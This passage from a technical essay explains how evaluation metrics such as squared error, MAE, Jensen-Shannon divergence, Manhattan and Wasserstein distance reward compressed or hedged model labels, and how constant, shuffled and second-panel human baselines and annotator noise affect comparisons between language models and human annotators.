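The derivative with respect to k is 2k − 2r, which is zero when k = r. **For a given correlation, squared error is lowest when the spread ratio equals the correlation.** If a model's scores correlate with human scores at 0.6, squared error is lowest when they vary 60% as much as the human scores. At any correlation between 0 and 1, minimizing squared error therefore requires the model's scores to vary less than the human scores.

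An earlier decomposition by Murphy (1988), in *Skill Scores Based on the Mean Square Error and Their Relationships to the Correlation Coefficient*, makes this easier to see:

MSE / s_h² = (1 − r²) + (k − r)² + b²

Only 1 − r² remains when the spread is ideal and there is no bias.

Gupta and colleagues found this effect when they tuned a simulation to 49 Austrian river basins. When they tuned it on squared error, the spread ratio was close to the correlation in most basins, and only 18% of the basins had a simulated spread within 10% of the real one. They then tuned it on a criterion that gives correlation, spread and bias equal weight, and all 49 came within 10%. On the Zaya River, the second tuning raised the correlation from 0.714 to 0.733, moved the spread ratio from 0.871 to 1.026 and removed almost all the bias, but the squared error rose from about 52% to 55% of the variance of the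 real flow.

Language models can end up near the squared-error optimum without any tuning on human scores. In the essay study, the median model's spread was 0.62 times the human spread, and its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.53. With those figures, the formula gives a squared error of about 0.73 times the human variance, ignoring bias. The spread that minimizes squared error would give 0.72, and the full human spread would give 0.94. This calculation is rough because it uses a rank correlation and combines medians across models. Rangel and Davalos rightly treat the compressed spread as a fault, since the models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people scored 6. But a team that looked only at squared error would see almost no benefit from fixing it.

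A team can avoid rewarding compression by judging a model on rank correlation instead of average error. Hallmen and André (2026) did this in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, with a regression that predicts experts' 1-to-5 ratings of simulated counselling sessions. Most of the experts' ratings were 3 or 4, so a model could keep its absolute error fairly low by giving every session a score in that range. The regression's rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.53. Its main inputs were scores from small language models, and Hallmen and André rejected any candidate language model whose scores barely varied across 30 pilot sessions.

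### When a constant beats an informed model

Always predicting the human average gives no spread and no bias, so the squared error is 1 in units of the human variance. An unbiased model with the same spread as the human labels has an error of 2(1 − r), which is greater than 1 whenever r is below 0.5. **So a model can have the right average, the right spread and a correlation of 0.49, and still have a higher squared error than a constant.** More generally, an unbiased model has a lower error than the constant only if the ratio of its spread to the human spread is less than twice its correlation.

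Two invented models show how this can affect a ranking. Their correlations are close to those of GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-8B on EmoBank's arousal scale. Neither invented model has any bias, and the errors are in units of the human variance.

| | Correlation | Spread ratio | Squared error | Squared error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.34 | 1 | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| Model B | 0.19 | 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
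| Constant | undefined | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Before recalibration, the order is reversed, with the constant first and Model A, which tracks people best, last. Model A's whole error of 1.32 comes from the correlation term. Model B's correlation is worse, but its smaller spread halves that term to 0.81. Adding 0.25 for its lack of spread brings Model B's error to 1.06, still well below Model A's.

Recalibration here means fitting a straight line that predicts the human score from the model's score, by least squares, and using the line's predictions instead of the original scores. It multiplies each score's distance from the average by r / k, which is 0.34 for Model A and 0.38 for Model B. Each model then has the ideal spread for its correlation, and its error is 1 − r². Model A moves into first place. Both models now beat the constant, though Model B only barely does. (In practice the line has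 to come from a sample of human-labelled items, so the gain would be a little smaller.)

Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, recommend comparing forecasts after least-squares recalibration when their makers tuned them for different scores. The square root of the recalibrated MSE is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the outcomes, so it depends on the forecasts only through r, their correlation with the outcomes. Mayer and Yang compared two sets of solar power forecasts, one tuned for squared error and one for absolute error. Before recalibration, the squared-error set improved on a simple reference by 36.1% and the absolute-error set by 33.7%. After recalibration, the figures were 36.4% and 36.1%, so nearly all of the difference had come from calibration. They warn that the measure describes a forecast's potential, so a badly biased forecast can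 do well on it and still be useless until someone corrects the bias.

Recalibration leaves the correlation unchanged, so it doesn't improve a model's ability to tell items apart. It also makes the scores less like human scores as measured by concordance, a version of correlation that drops when averages or spreads differ. Model A's concordance falls from 0.34 to 0.21 after recalibration, even though its squared error falls by a third. Before recalibration, Model B's concordance is 0.15 and the constant's is 0, so concordance already ranks the three in the sensible order.

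Pandit and Schuller (2019), in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient...*, prove that a lower MSE does not imply a higher concordance. They also note that a series of contests in recognising emotion from audio and video switched from the square root of the MSE to concordance for picking winners. This would matter a great deal for models like A and B.

No choice of spread can both minimize squared error and match the spread of the outcomes. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) prove this for linear regression in *Kling-Gupta linear regression*, using Gupta and colleagues' criterion of correlation, spread and bias. Stretching least-squares predictions to match the spread of the outcomes keeps their average and correlation with the outcomes but raises the squared error. In the units used here, the increase is (1 − r)², or 0.44 for Model A.

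### From squared error to mean absolute error

Most studies of model labels report MAE, so the results need converting to MAE. If the gaps between model and human scores follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the MAE is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times their standard deviation. In units of the human standard deviation, the MAE is then 0.92 for Model A, 0.82 for Model B and 0.80 for the constant. After recalibration, it is 0.75 for Model A and 0.78 for Model B.

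These differences are small, and they stay fairly small even when the correlation is respectable. GPT-5.4-mini's valence ratings in EmoBank correlated at 0.67 with people's. A model with that correlation, the ideal spread and no bias would still have an MAE of 0.59, about a quarter below the constant prediction's.

On EmoBank, human scores have standard deviations of 0.48 to 0.68 across the three scales. Inoshita and colleagues don't report a constant baseline, but these standard deviations suggest it would have an MAE of roughly 0.38 to 0.54, depending on the scale. Qwen3-8B's errors ranged from 0.34 to 0.50. Averaged over the scales, the constant's estimated MAE would be between 0.44 and 0.49, a little worse than Qwen3-8B's 0.412. It would be better than GPT-5.4-mini's 0.512 and Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.548, though those two models had the strongest correlations on every scale.

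The estimate is probably somewhat too high. Human ratings often cluster near the middle of the scale more than they would in a normal distribution, which lowers the MAE of a constant prediction. For the essay scores, the constant's MAE of 0.79 is 0.74 times the standard deviation of 1.06. If that ratio replaced 0.80, the average for EmoBank would be between 0.41 and 0.46, and Qwen3-8B's lead over a constant could disappear. The human ratings are public, so anyone with the list of sampled sentences could compute the exact figure.

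The rule that the best spread ratio equals the correlation is exact only for squared error. It carries over to MAE when the scores and gaps are normally distributed, because the mean and median are then equal. When outcomes are skewed, the mean and median differ, and MAE can reward a different amount of compression than squared error does. Mayer and Yang report that solar forecasts tuned for absolute error vary nearly as much as the actual output, while those tuned for squared error vary too little.

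### When compressed scores are the right answer

Compressing scores towards the average is the correct response to uncertainty if the goal is to predict each item's expected human score. *REAL* (2026), which trains language models to grade text, proves that predicting the expected score, given the text and the model's reasoning about it, gives the lowest possible squared error. *TRACT* (2025) builds the same rule into the training of its graders. A grader that followed the rule perfectly would give compressed scores whenever the text left any doubt about how people would score it.

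When the relationship between model and human scores is linear, the comments that an ideally shrunk model scores at 3.4 have an average human score of 3.4. Such a model's scores are therefore better for estimating the average hostility of a forum, or the expected rating of a single comment, than scores with a spread closer to that of human scores.

A low error is not evidence that the model can tell items apart. Gupta and colleagues explain why with river-flow forecasts. The actual flow matches a given forecast on average, but forecasts for actual floods are too low, because the line that predicts forecast flow from actual flow has a slope of only r², the squared correlation between the two.

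If human hostility scores for the 40,000 comments in the first section are roughly normal, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, people would rate about 6,300 comments at 4 or higher. A model whose scores have a correlation of 0.34 with the human scores, and the spread that minimizes squared error, would rate only about 65 comments that high. A moderator who searched for comments the model scored at 4 or above would miss almost all the hostile ones.

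Stretching the model's scores to the human spread would bring the number of flagged comments back to about 6,300. But people would rate only about 31% of those at 4 or higher, compared with 16% of comments picked at random. The moderator would get the same list by leaving the scores compressed and taking the 6,300 highest.

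## What Jensen-Shannon divergence and other distances reward

Like an average error, an average distance between label distributions affects which answer scores best when a model's prediction is uncertain. When the label people chose is hard to predict, a model can often lower its expected JSD by spreading its probability over several labels. Other distances favor different answers, and some favor more certainty than the available information supports.

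### When every annotator agrees

Suppose all the annotators gave an item the label y, and the model gives y a share of q. The midpoint distribution then has (1 + q) / 2 on y and half the model's share on every other label. In the JSD formula, the human sum is log₂(2 / (1 + q)). The model's sum is q log₂(2q / (1 + q)) for y, plus 1 − q for the other labels, because the model's share of each of those is exactly twice the midpoint and log₂ 2 is 1. Averaging the two sums and simplifying gives

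JSD = 1 − ½ [(1 + q) log₂(1 + q) − q log₂ q]

JSD depends only on q, the probability the model gives the correct label, and not on how the model divides the rest among the wrong labels. As q rises from 0 to 1, JSD falls from 1 to 0, much faster at first. Raising q from 0 to 0.1 lowers JSD by 0.24, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by only 0.05. Moving a little probability from the model's top label to the runner-up therefore raises JSD slightly if the top label is correct and lowers it a lot if the runner-up is.

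With three labels, a model that gives each one a third scores 0.46 on every unanimous item. A model that puts everything on one label scores 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, so its average on these items is the share it gets wrong. It must get more than 54% of them right to beat the uniform guess. With two labels the threshold is 69%, and with 28 it is 11%.

### A hedge that adds no knowledge

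Take a model that labels comments for emotion, on a set where the annotators of each comment all agree. The model's favourite label is right on 45% of the comments, "neutral" is right on 35%, and some other label is right on the remaining 20%. If the model puts everything on its favourite, its mean JSD is 0.55. If it always splits its probability equally between its favourite and "neutral", it scores 0.31 on 80% of the comments and 1 on the rest:

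0.8 × 0.311 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.45

The model has learned nothing about the comments between the first calculation and the second. A rival that picked the right label on 54% of them, and was always certain, would score 0.46 and lose to the hedge. (On GoEmotions, the zero-shot model with the lowest JSD also overused "neutral", though it tracked people's labels best too.)

This result depends on which version of JSD a paper uses. Changing the base of the logarithm doesn't affect the order of models, but taking the square root of each item's JSD before averaging can reverse it. An item that scored 0.31 now scores 0.56, so the hedge averages 0.65 while the confident model still averages 0.55. With the square root and three labels, even a model that picked a label at random with full certainty would average 0.67, slightly better than the uniform guess at 0.68. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*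 reports the divergence in six tables and its square root in three.

### Uncertainty about the label and disagreement among people

The half-and-half answer is a reasonable way to express the model's uncertainty, but it misdescribes the annotators, who agreed on every comment. JSD compares the answer with the distribution of human labels, so it scores the model's uncertainty as if it were a prediction that the annotators would disagree.

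*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) illustrates these two uses of a model's probabilities with a question-answering system. If the system has to decline questions it is likely to get wrong, its probabilities should show how likely it is to be right. If a question has several defensible answers, the probabilities should show what share of people would give each one. A uniform distribution could therefore mean either that every answer is plausible or that nobody should trust the prediction.

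Prompting the model for the proportion of people who would choose each label doesn't fully solve the problem. A model may assign a 50% probability to everyone on a panel choosing one label and a 50% probability to everyone choosing the other. The forecast with the lowest expected JSD is then a 50–50 split, even though the model assigns that split zero probability.

Scoring unanimous and divided items separately helps because a pooled average could hide that a model's answers are too spread out on clear items and too concentrated on divided ones. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge how urgently a person needs medical care. Five emergency physicians rated each case whose existing label didn't fit the benchmark's scale. The benchmark separates 697 consensus cases from 217 on which the physicians' ratings differed widely. Twelve models answered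 each case five times, and on the divided cases their answers were generally more concentrated than the physicians'.

The opposite confusion arises when researchers score a distribution against the majority label. If a panel splits 60 to 40 and a model predicts that split, its squared error against the majority label, summed over both labels, is 0.32. A model that puts all its probability on the majority label scores 0. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports a squared error of 0.826 against the majority label for its own classifier, which was trained on the annotators' label shares, compared with 0.763 to 0.790 for the baselines. The paper makes the same argument, calling its classifier's higher error a structural consequence of matching the annotators.

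Its results only partly fit that explanation. Each baseline did slightly better when trained on majority labels than on label shares, as the explanation predicts. But the new classifier did worse, at 0.847, even though training on majority labels should have made it less faithful to disagreement, so something besides faithfulness must have raised its error.

### Which scores reward an honest forecast

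Hedging improved the JSD in the emotion example, but distances do not always reward forecasts closer to the middle. Suppose a model can't tell a group of comments apart, each comment has a yes-or-no label from a single annotator, and 30% of the labels are "yes". An honest forecast for each comment is 0.30. The table gives the expected scores for that forecast and three others, and lower is better for every score.

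| Forecast for "yes" | JSD | Square root of JSD | Manhattan distance | Squared error | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.300 | infinite |
| 0.18 | 0.258 | 0.457 | 0.744 | 0.224 | 0.943 |
| 0.30 | 0.266 | 0.499 | 0.840 | 0.210 | 0.881 |
| 0.50 | 0.311 | 0.558 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 1.000 |

(Squared error here is for the "yes" share alone. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label the annotator chose.)

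The honest forecast has the lowest squared error and the lowest log score. JSD is lowest when the forecast probability of "yes" is near 0.18, which is more lopsided than the evidence supports. Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences in share) and the square root of JSD are both lowest when the model gives "yes" no probability. In the emotion example, too, the confident model scores better on Manhattan distance than the half-and-half hedge, at 1.10 to 1.20. Switching from JSD to Manhattan distance would reverse the order of the two strategies.

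A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster can't improve the expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. Squared error and the log score are proper, while JSD and Manhattan distance aren't. The difference is easy to overlook because all four are lowest when the forecast equals the human shares. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) points out that squared error (the Brier score) extends naturally from yes-or-no outcomes to shares between 0 and 1. Whether a score is proper matters when the forecaster can't know the shares in advance, or when the shares come from a small sample of annotators.

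Climate scientists face the same problem when they compare a simulated distribution with a limited number of observations. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (2013) extends propriety to this case. A distance is proper for samples of a given size if, on average over such samples, the true distribution scores at least as well as any other. Distances derived from proper scoring rules are proper for every sample size, but other commonly used distances are not.

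The size of the distortion depends on how many annotators label each comment. If five annotators label each comment and each says "yes" with probability 0.3, expected JSD is lowest at a forecast of about 0.28, which is close enough to 0.30 to ignore the difference in most work. Expected Manhattan distance is lowest at 0.20, the median share in panels of five, so minimizing it still clearly understates the minority view. The best forecast under squared error and the log score is still 0.30.

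A proper score still doesn't separate a model's doubt about the label from disagreement among annotators. A forecast of 0.30 could be honest for comments that each get a "yes" from 30% of people, or for a set in which 30% of comments get a unanimous "yes" and the rest a unanimous "no". With one annotator per comment, the two cases look the same in the data. With large panels, forecasting 0.30 for every comment gives a squared error of almost 0 in the first case and 0.21 in the second.

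*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) splits the squared error in a way that makes the second case visible. It groups items by the model's forecast and computes

error = calibration − resolution + irreducible part

Calibration is the squared gap between the average forecast and the average human share within each group, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the average human share differs from group to group, so higher is better. The last term is how much human shares vary from item to item. For the set of unanimous comments, a forecast of 0.30 everywhere has perfect calibration, no resolution and an irreducible part of 0.21. A model that told the two kinds of comment apart would have a resolution of 0.21 and no error at all. ("Irreducible" is an unfortunate name for something that a better model can cancel out.)

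### From cross-entropy to Manhattan distance

Cross-entropy extends the log score to a panel. With p for the human shares and q for the model's,

cross-entropy = −Σ pₖ log₂ qₖ

which is the log score averaged over the annotators. It is proper, but it has two awkward features. First, a perfect forecast doesn't score 0. When annotators split evenly between two labels, a model that forecasts exactly that scores 1 bit. On a unanimous item, a model that gives the right label only 60% scores 0.74. Subtracting the entropy of the human labels gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and ranks models identically. Second, cross-entropy is infinite if a model gives no probability to a label that even one annotator chose, and a few confident misses can dominate an average.

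Jensen-Shannon distance and KL divergence can rank the same two models in opposite order, as they did in a study by Nie and colleagues. Some of the models in the study chose the likelier of two explanations for how a short story reached its ending, and 100 people had answered the same question. The language model ALBERT matched the majority on 85% of the stories and the smaller DistilBERT on 61%. ALBERT also had the lower Jensen-Shannon distance, 0.221 against 0.310, but its KL divergence was nearly three times as high, 2.96 against 1.03. Nie and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT's answers were often close to an even split, which avoids heavily penalized errors. Both models are now old, but any confident model can show the same pattern.

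The organisers of the LeWiDi competitions in predicting annotator disagreement stopped using cross-entropy in 2025. Leonardelli and colleagues attribute the change to a 2024 paper by Rizzi and colleagues, who showed that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and found Manhattan and Euclidean distance more suitable for tasks with two labels. Rizzi and colleagues also warned that none of the measures they studied gave a fair comparison when there were more than two labels. LeWiDi-2025 still used a version of Manhattan distance for its three-label inference task, as well as for yes-or-no judgments of irony.

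Leonardelli and colleagues considered the new distances intuitive and robust in use. They are easier to read, since 0 always means a perfect match and no single item can produce an infinite score. But the irony dataset has about five annotators per item, and with so few, Manhattan distance favours predictions that understate the minority. Entrants noticed that Manhattan distance would decide the ranking. The PromotionGo team trained its irony system directly on the absolute differences in share that this distance adds up, and tied for first place.

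The choice between proper and improper scores can also change which method ranks first. Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, compared six ways of training classifiers on four datasets of misogyny, abuse, hate speech and offensiveness. One version of their method had the lowest cross-entropy and squared error on all four datasets, but did not have the lowest Manhattan distance on any of them. On abusive dialogue, its cross-entropy was 0.21, against 0.57 for a simple vote among five models, but the vote had the lower Manhattan distance (0.165 against 0.185).

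More lopsided forecasts from the vote could explain this, although Cui and colleagues didn't test that explanation. They chose their method's settings for low cross-entropy, which gave it an advantage on that score. At least one of the Manhattan figures is wrong or on another scale. The table lists 4.81 for one baseline on the abuse data, but the Manhattan distance between two distributions can't exceed 2.

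Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, tested two kinds of hedging under the newer distances, and only one helped. They asked Qwen3-32B ten times for a forecast of the human shares and averaged the answers, which lowered the distance on all four datasets, for instance from 1.00 to 0.91 on sarcasm ratings and from 0.26 to 0.24 on irony. Blending a forecast with the uniform distribution made it flatter but no closer to the human shares. They explain that averaging flattens a forecast only where the model's ten answers differ, while blending flattens every forecast.

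Part of the gain from averaging is arithmetic. Under Manhattan or Wasserstein distance, an averaged forecast never scores worse than its components do on average. When the annotators are unanimous, it scores the same, because both distances are then a weighted sum of the model's shares. Any improvement should therefore have come from items on which the annotators differed, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. Under JSD, averaging would also have improved the score on unanimous items by hedging.

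### Labels with an order

Manhattan distance and JSD ignore the order of labels. AcuityBench has four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. If every physician says "emergency department" and a model puts all its probability on another level, its JSD is 1 whether that level is "within 48 hours" or "stay at home". The Wasserstein distance is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second.

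Taking the order of the ratings into account also brings back the incentive to predict near the middle. If all the annotators agree on a rating, or there is only one annotator, the Wasserstein distance is the average gap between that rating and the model's possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. A model that is uncertain about the rating then minimises its expected distance by putting all its probability on the median, just as it would under mean absolute error. For the ambiguous product review in the previous section, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for one, three and five stars, reporting those probabilities gives an expected distance of 1.8, while putting all the probability on three stars gives 1.4. The model therefore gets a better expected score by predicting three stars with certainty, even though it has five stars as more likely.

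Squaring the gaps between the running totals, instead of taking their absolute size, removes this incentive:

Σ (Pₖ − Qₖ)²

The true distribution for the review now scores 0.90, and certainty about three stars still scores 1.4. This score is the rating-scale form of the integrated quadratic distance, which *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* recommends for numerical quantities. Like Wasserstein distance, it penalizes larger errors more, and it is also proper.

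Neither version accounts for whether a model rates cases too urgent or not urgent enough. When Linzmayer and colleagues asked models to pick an urgency level for the clear cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 79.3% and GPT-5-mini on 78.0%. Gemini rated 18.2% of the cases too urgent and 2.5% not urgent enough, whereas GPT-5-mini rated 5.5% too urgent and 16.5% not urgent enough. Most models' errors were off by one level, so the two models would get about the same distance score. But needless trips to hospital and delayed care for serious conditions have very different consequences.

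### Rare answers and the chi-square score

Chi-square divergence divides each squared difference by the human share:

χ² = Σ (qₖ − pₖ)² / pₖ

The χ² distance counts a mismatch on an answer that few people gave much more heavily than the same mismatch on a popular one. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) used it alongside Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and two small Llama models, to answer a survey as a population of 20 people who monitor organisations for cyberattacks. An earlier study had put the questions to 20 real practitioners. The models' answers looked close to the practitioners' when similarity was measured as 1 − JSD, but most models matched poorly, and their ranking changed, when it was measured as 1 / (1 + χ²).

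The researchers conclude that the models reproduced the overall shape of the human answers but gave too much weight to rare options. To see how much the two scores can differ, suppose 60%, 35% and 5% of practitioners choose three options, and a model forecasts 50%, 30% and 20%. The JSD score is 0.96, but the chi-square score is 0.68. Almost all of the chi-square divergence comes from the third option.

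JSD and chi-square compare the same two sets of shares, and neither is more absolute than the other, although Giarimpampa and colleagues describe the JSD result as relative similarity and the chi-square result as absolute fit. The JSD score looks high partly because of its scale. If the model in the invented case had the order backwards, with 5%, 35% and 60%, it would still score 0.60. But JSD can show a poor match, as it did when the same researchers compared models with annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025.

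In a survey this small, one person's answer can change the chi-square score sharply. The 5% in the invented case is one person out of 20. If that person had chosen the first option, the human share of the third would be 0, the chi-square divergence would be infinite and the score would drop from 0.68 to 0. The JSD score would drop only from 0.96 to 0.89. With 20 respondents, an option that 5% of all practitioners favour has a 36% chance of getting no votes.

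## Setting baselines: constant guesses, shuffled outputs and a second human panel

A JSD of 0.30 or an MAE of 0.5 is hard to interpret without two other scores on the same items, one for a predictor whose guesses don't depend on the item and one for a second group of people. A team can usually compute both from the human labels it has already collected.

### Predictors that know nothing about the items

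For ratings, the simplest baseline gives every item the same score. That score should be the median human score if the team reports MAE and the mean if it reports squared error, because these constants give the lowest error. For distributions, the equivalent baseline gives every item the overall human label shares. If people called 30% of comments hateful, it assigns each comment a 30% chance of being called hateful. A uniform guess instead gives every label an equal share.

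Another baseline shuffles the model's own outputs across items, so that comment 1 might get the model's answer for comment 212. Shuffling leaves the model's label shares, average and spread unchanged but breaks the link between each output and its item. A single shuffle can score unusually well by chance, so the team should average the scores from about 1,000 shuffles.

Suppose that 30% of comments are hateful and that each comment's annotators all agree. A model also calls 30% of the comments hateful, always with full certainty, and labels 70% of all comments correctly.

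| Prediction | Mean JSD |
|---|---|
| Overall human shares for every comment | 0.27 |
| The model | 0.30 |
| Uniform guess | 0.31 |
| The model's outputs, shuffled | 0.42 |

The model scores much better than its own shuffled outputs, so its labels carry some information about the comments. Half of the comments it labels hateful are hateful, compared with 30% of all comments. But it scores worse than the constant guess because its predictions are far too confident. If it predicted the true rates, 50% for the comments it flags and 21% for the rest, its JSD would fall to 0.25, lower than the constant's.

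The shuffle is at least as easy to beat as the best constant. Shuffling gives each item an unrelated output, so the expected error is an average of the errors that many constant guesses would get, and it can't be lower than the best constant's error. A model that clearly beats the best constant must therefore produce outputs that contain information about individual items. If a model beats only the shuffle, its outputs contain such information but are poorly calibrated, and may need only recalibration. A model that can't beat the shuffle shows no sign of telling items apart. The uniform guess is the least informative baseline, since a model can beat it just by reflecting which labels are common.

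For squared error, shuffling the model's outputs raises the error by 2·r·s_m·s_h on average, where r is the correlation between model and human labels, and s_m and s_h are their standard deviations. The invented Models A and B had higher error than the constant guess before recalibration, but shuffling would raise their error further, from 1.32 to 2.00 for Model A and from 1.06 to 1.25 for Model B. This increase depends on spread as well as correlation, so it is a poor way to rank models.

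Some real systems also score worse than a constant guess. In the 2025 competition on annotator disagreement, Leonardelli and colleagues included a baseline that gave every item the most frequent distribution in the training data. On sarcasm ratings, this baseline had a Wasserstein distance of 1.17. The best system reached 0.75, but three entries did worse than the baseline, with distances between 1.30 and 1.45. In another task, systems predicted which label each annotator had chosen. For irony, always predicting the most frequent label gave an error rate of 0.316, and only the winning team, at 0.289, did significantly better.

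The most frequent distribution isn't necessarily the best constant guess, so some of these baselines may have been too easy to beat. On paraphrase ratings, the constant scored 3.23, hardly better than random predictions at 3.35. For Wasserstein distance, the best constant is the distribution whose running total at each point on the scale equals the median of the human running totals across items.

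### What a second panel would score

The human ceiling is how well a second group of annotators agrees with the first. To estimate it, a team randomly splits each item's annotators into two groups, scores one group against the other, and averages the scores over many splits.

Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, report both a shuffled baseline and a human one. Five trained students labelled 1,428 passages, and four of them labelled another 756. They decided whether each passage expressed solidarity with migrants, anti-solidarity, a mixture or neither. Solidarity and anti-solidarity each had four subtypes, making ten detailed labels in all. The researchers compared the students' votes with those of three open models, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5 and gpt-oss-120B, treated as a committee with one vote each.

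| Comparison | JSD, ten detailed labels | JSD, four broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| Humans against humans, ten random splits | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Model committee against humans | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Single models against humans | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| Shuffled outputs against humans | 0.69 | 0.47 |

On the detailed labels, the committee scores close to humans, closing 88% of the gap between the shuffled score and the human score. On the broad labels, which are easier, it closes only 71% of the gap, and its JSD is nearly twice the human figure.

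The comparison has no constant baseline, which would have been a harder test than the shuffle. Such a baseline would predict the overall label shares for every passage. Based on the study's label counts, its JSD would be roughly 0.65 on the detailed labels and 0.46 on the broad ones if the students had been unanimous on every passage. The students often disagreed, which helps a spread-out prediction. For example, when two of four students choose compassionate solidarity, one chooses group-based solidarity and one chooses "none", the constant's JSD is only 0.21. A constant might therefore come close to the single models on the detailed labels, because those models put everything on one label and get no credit for a near miss.

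Kostikova and colleagues conclude from the committee's lead over the single models that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement. Part of that lead comes from the arithmetic of averaging, which guaranteed the committee a JSD no higher than its members' average of 0.49 on the detailed labels. Its majority vote was no more accurate on those labels than gpt-oss-120B alone. The models also shared many mistakes, with all three wrong in 743 of the committee's 1,112 errors across the two test sets. To support their conclusion, the researchers would have to show that the models disagree with one another on the same passages where people disagree.

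### Noise from small panels

Even a perfect model can't reach a JSD of 0 when there are few annotators. Take a yes-or-no item that divides the population evenly, and a model that correctly forecasts 50%. A panel of three is unanimous a quarter of the time, which gives a JSD of 0.311. Otherwise it splits two to one, which gives 0.021. The average is

0.25 × 0.311 + 0.75 × 0.021 = 0.093

| Annotators per panel | Perfect model against one panel | Two panels from the same population |
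|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The comparison between two human panels contains noise from both, so a perfect model should score well below the "human ceiling". In the parliamentary study, dividing four or five students into two groups leaves two or three people in each. Repeating the splits doesn't help much, because there are only three ways to divide four people into pairs. The committee's three votes, however, were compared with the full panel. On an evenly divided yes-or-no item, three ideal models that each voted like a random member of the population would average 0.15 against a panel of four, while two pairs of people would average 0.28. The committee's 0.39 is therefore further from the best possible score than a comparison with the human figure of 0.35 suggests.

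Using more labels also adds noise. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives the bias of JSD for word frequencies and finds that it increases with the number of distinct words and decreases with sample size. The same effect may explain why the committee seemed closest to human performance on the ten detailed labels, where the human comparison was noisiest.

A team can make the comparison fair by scoring both the model and one group of annotators against a second group, drawing as many labels from the model as there are people in the first group. A perfect model would then score the same as the first group on average.

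Large panels avoid most of the problem. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama and Mistral models, now outdated, on natural language inference items with 100 annotators each. The models' distributions were closer to the human ones than chance, and larger models were closer than smaller ones, but all were much further away than a second group of people. The human figure comes from Nie and colleagues, who report the square root of the divergence. If the model figures are plain divergences, taking their square roots to match would widen the gap.

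### Correcting for the noise

The team can correct squared error exactly for annotator noise if each item has at least two annotators. The noise in an item's average rating adds v/n to the expected squared error, where v is the variance of ratings for that item in the population and n is the number of annotators. The team can estimate v from the item's ratings (dividing by n − 1), subtract v/n from each item's squared error and then average the results. The same method works for the share of "yes" votes.

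Corrections for entropy and JSD are approximate. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard result that entropy computed from n samples over r categories is too low by about (r − 1)/(2n) nats. This formula assumes a large n. For three votes on an evenly divided yes-or-no item, it gives a shortfall of 0.24 bits, but the actual average is 0.31 bits.

*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) proposes a bootstrap correction for JSD. It treats the observed votes as the population, draws new panels from them, and subtracts the average rise in JSD that the resampling causes. In the example with three annotators, it would lower a perfect model's average JSD from 0.093 to 0.021. But the correction works only on averages. A unanimous panel always produces the same votes when resampled, so its JSD stays at 0.31, while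 a panel that splits two to one gets an impossible score of −0.08.

### More items or more annotators?

The best way to spend a labelling budget depends on the score. Consider the average signed error, which small panels don't bias. With B labels in total and n annotators per item, the variance of the estimate is

(n × σ_b² + σ_w²) / B

where σ_b² is how much the model's true error varies between items and σ_w² is the variance of individual ratings around each item's mean. The variance rises with n, so one label on each of many items gives the most precise estimate. But no number of extra items removes small-panel bias from MAE or JSD. Only more annotators per item can do that.

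Simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also show that the score matters. Adding ratings per item was better than adding items for telling two models apart by MAE, but the reverse held for a score that counts which model wins on more items. Even with 1,000 items, detecting a significant difference in MAE took at least 25 raters per item. Accounting for each rater's habits across items can raise that number. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) did so, the best number of raters for MAE on a chatbot-safety dataset rose from 40 to 100.

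*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested a different task, predicting the rest of an item's panel from some of its votes. On one emotion dataset, a first additional vote reduced the log score by 0.58 nats and a second by only 0.22. For this task, spreading a fixed budget across all the items beat concentrating it on a few at all 15 budget settings, and the difference was significant at 14.

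A validation team usually wants to cover many items and also have a reliable reference, and it can split its budget between the two. With 1,500 labels, it could have three people label each of 300 items and 20 people label each of another 30, choosing both sets at random. It would use the larger set for squared error and correlation, and the smaller one for JSD, the human ceiling and questions about disagreement.

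### When a model seems to beat people

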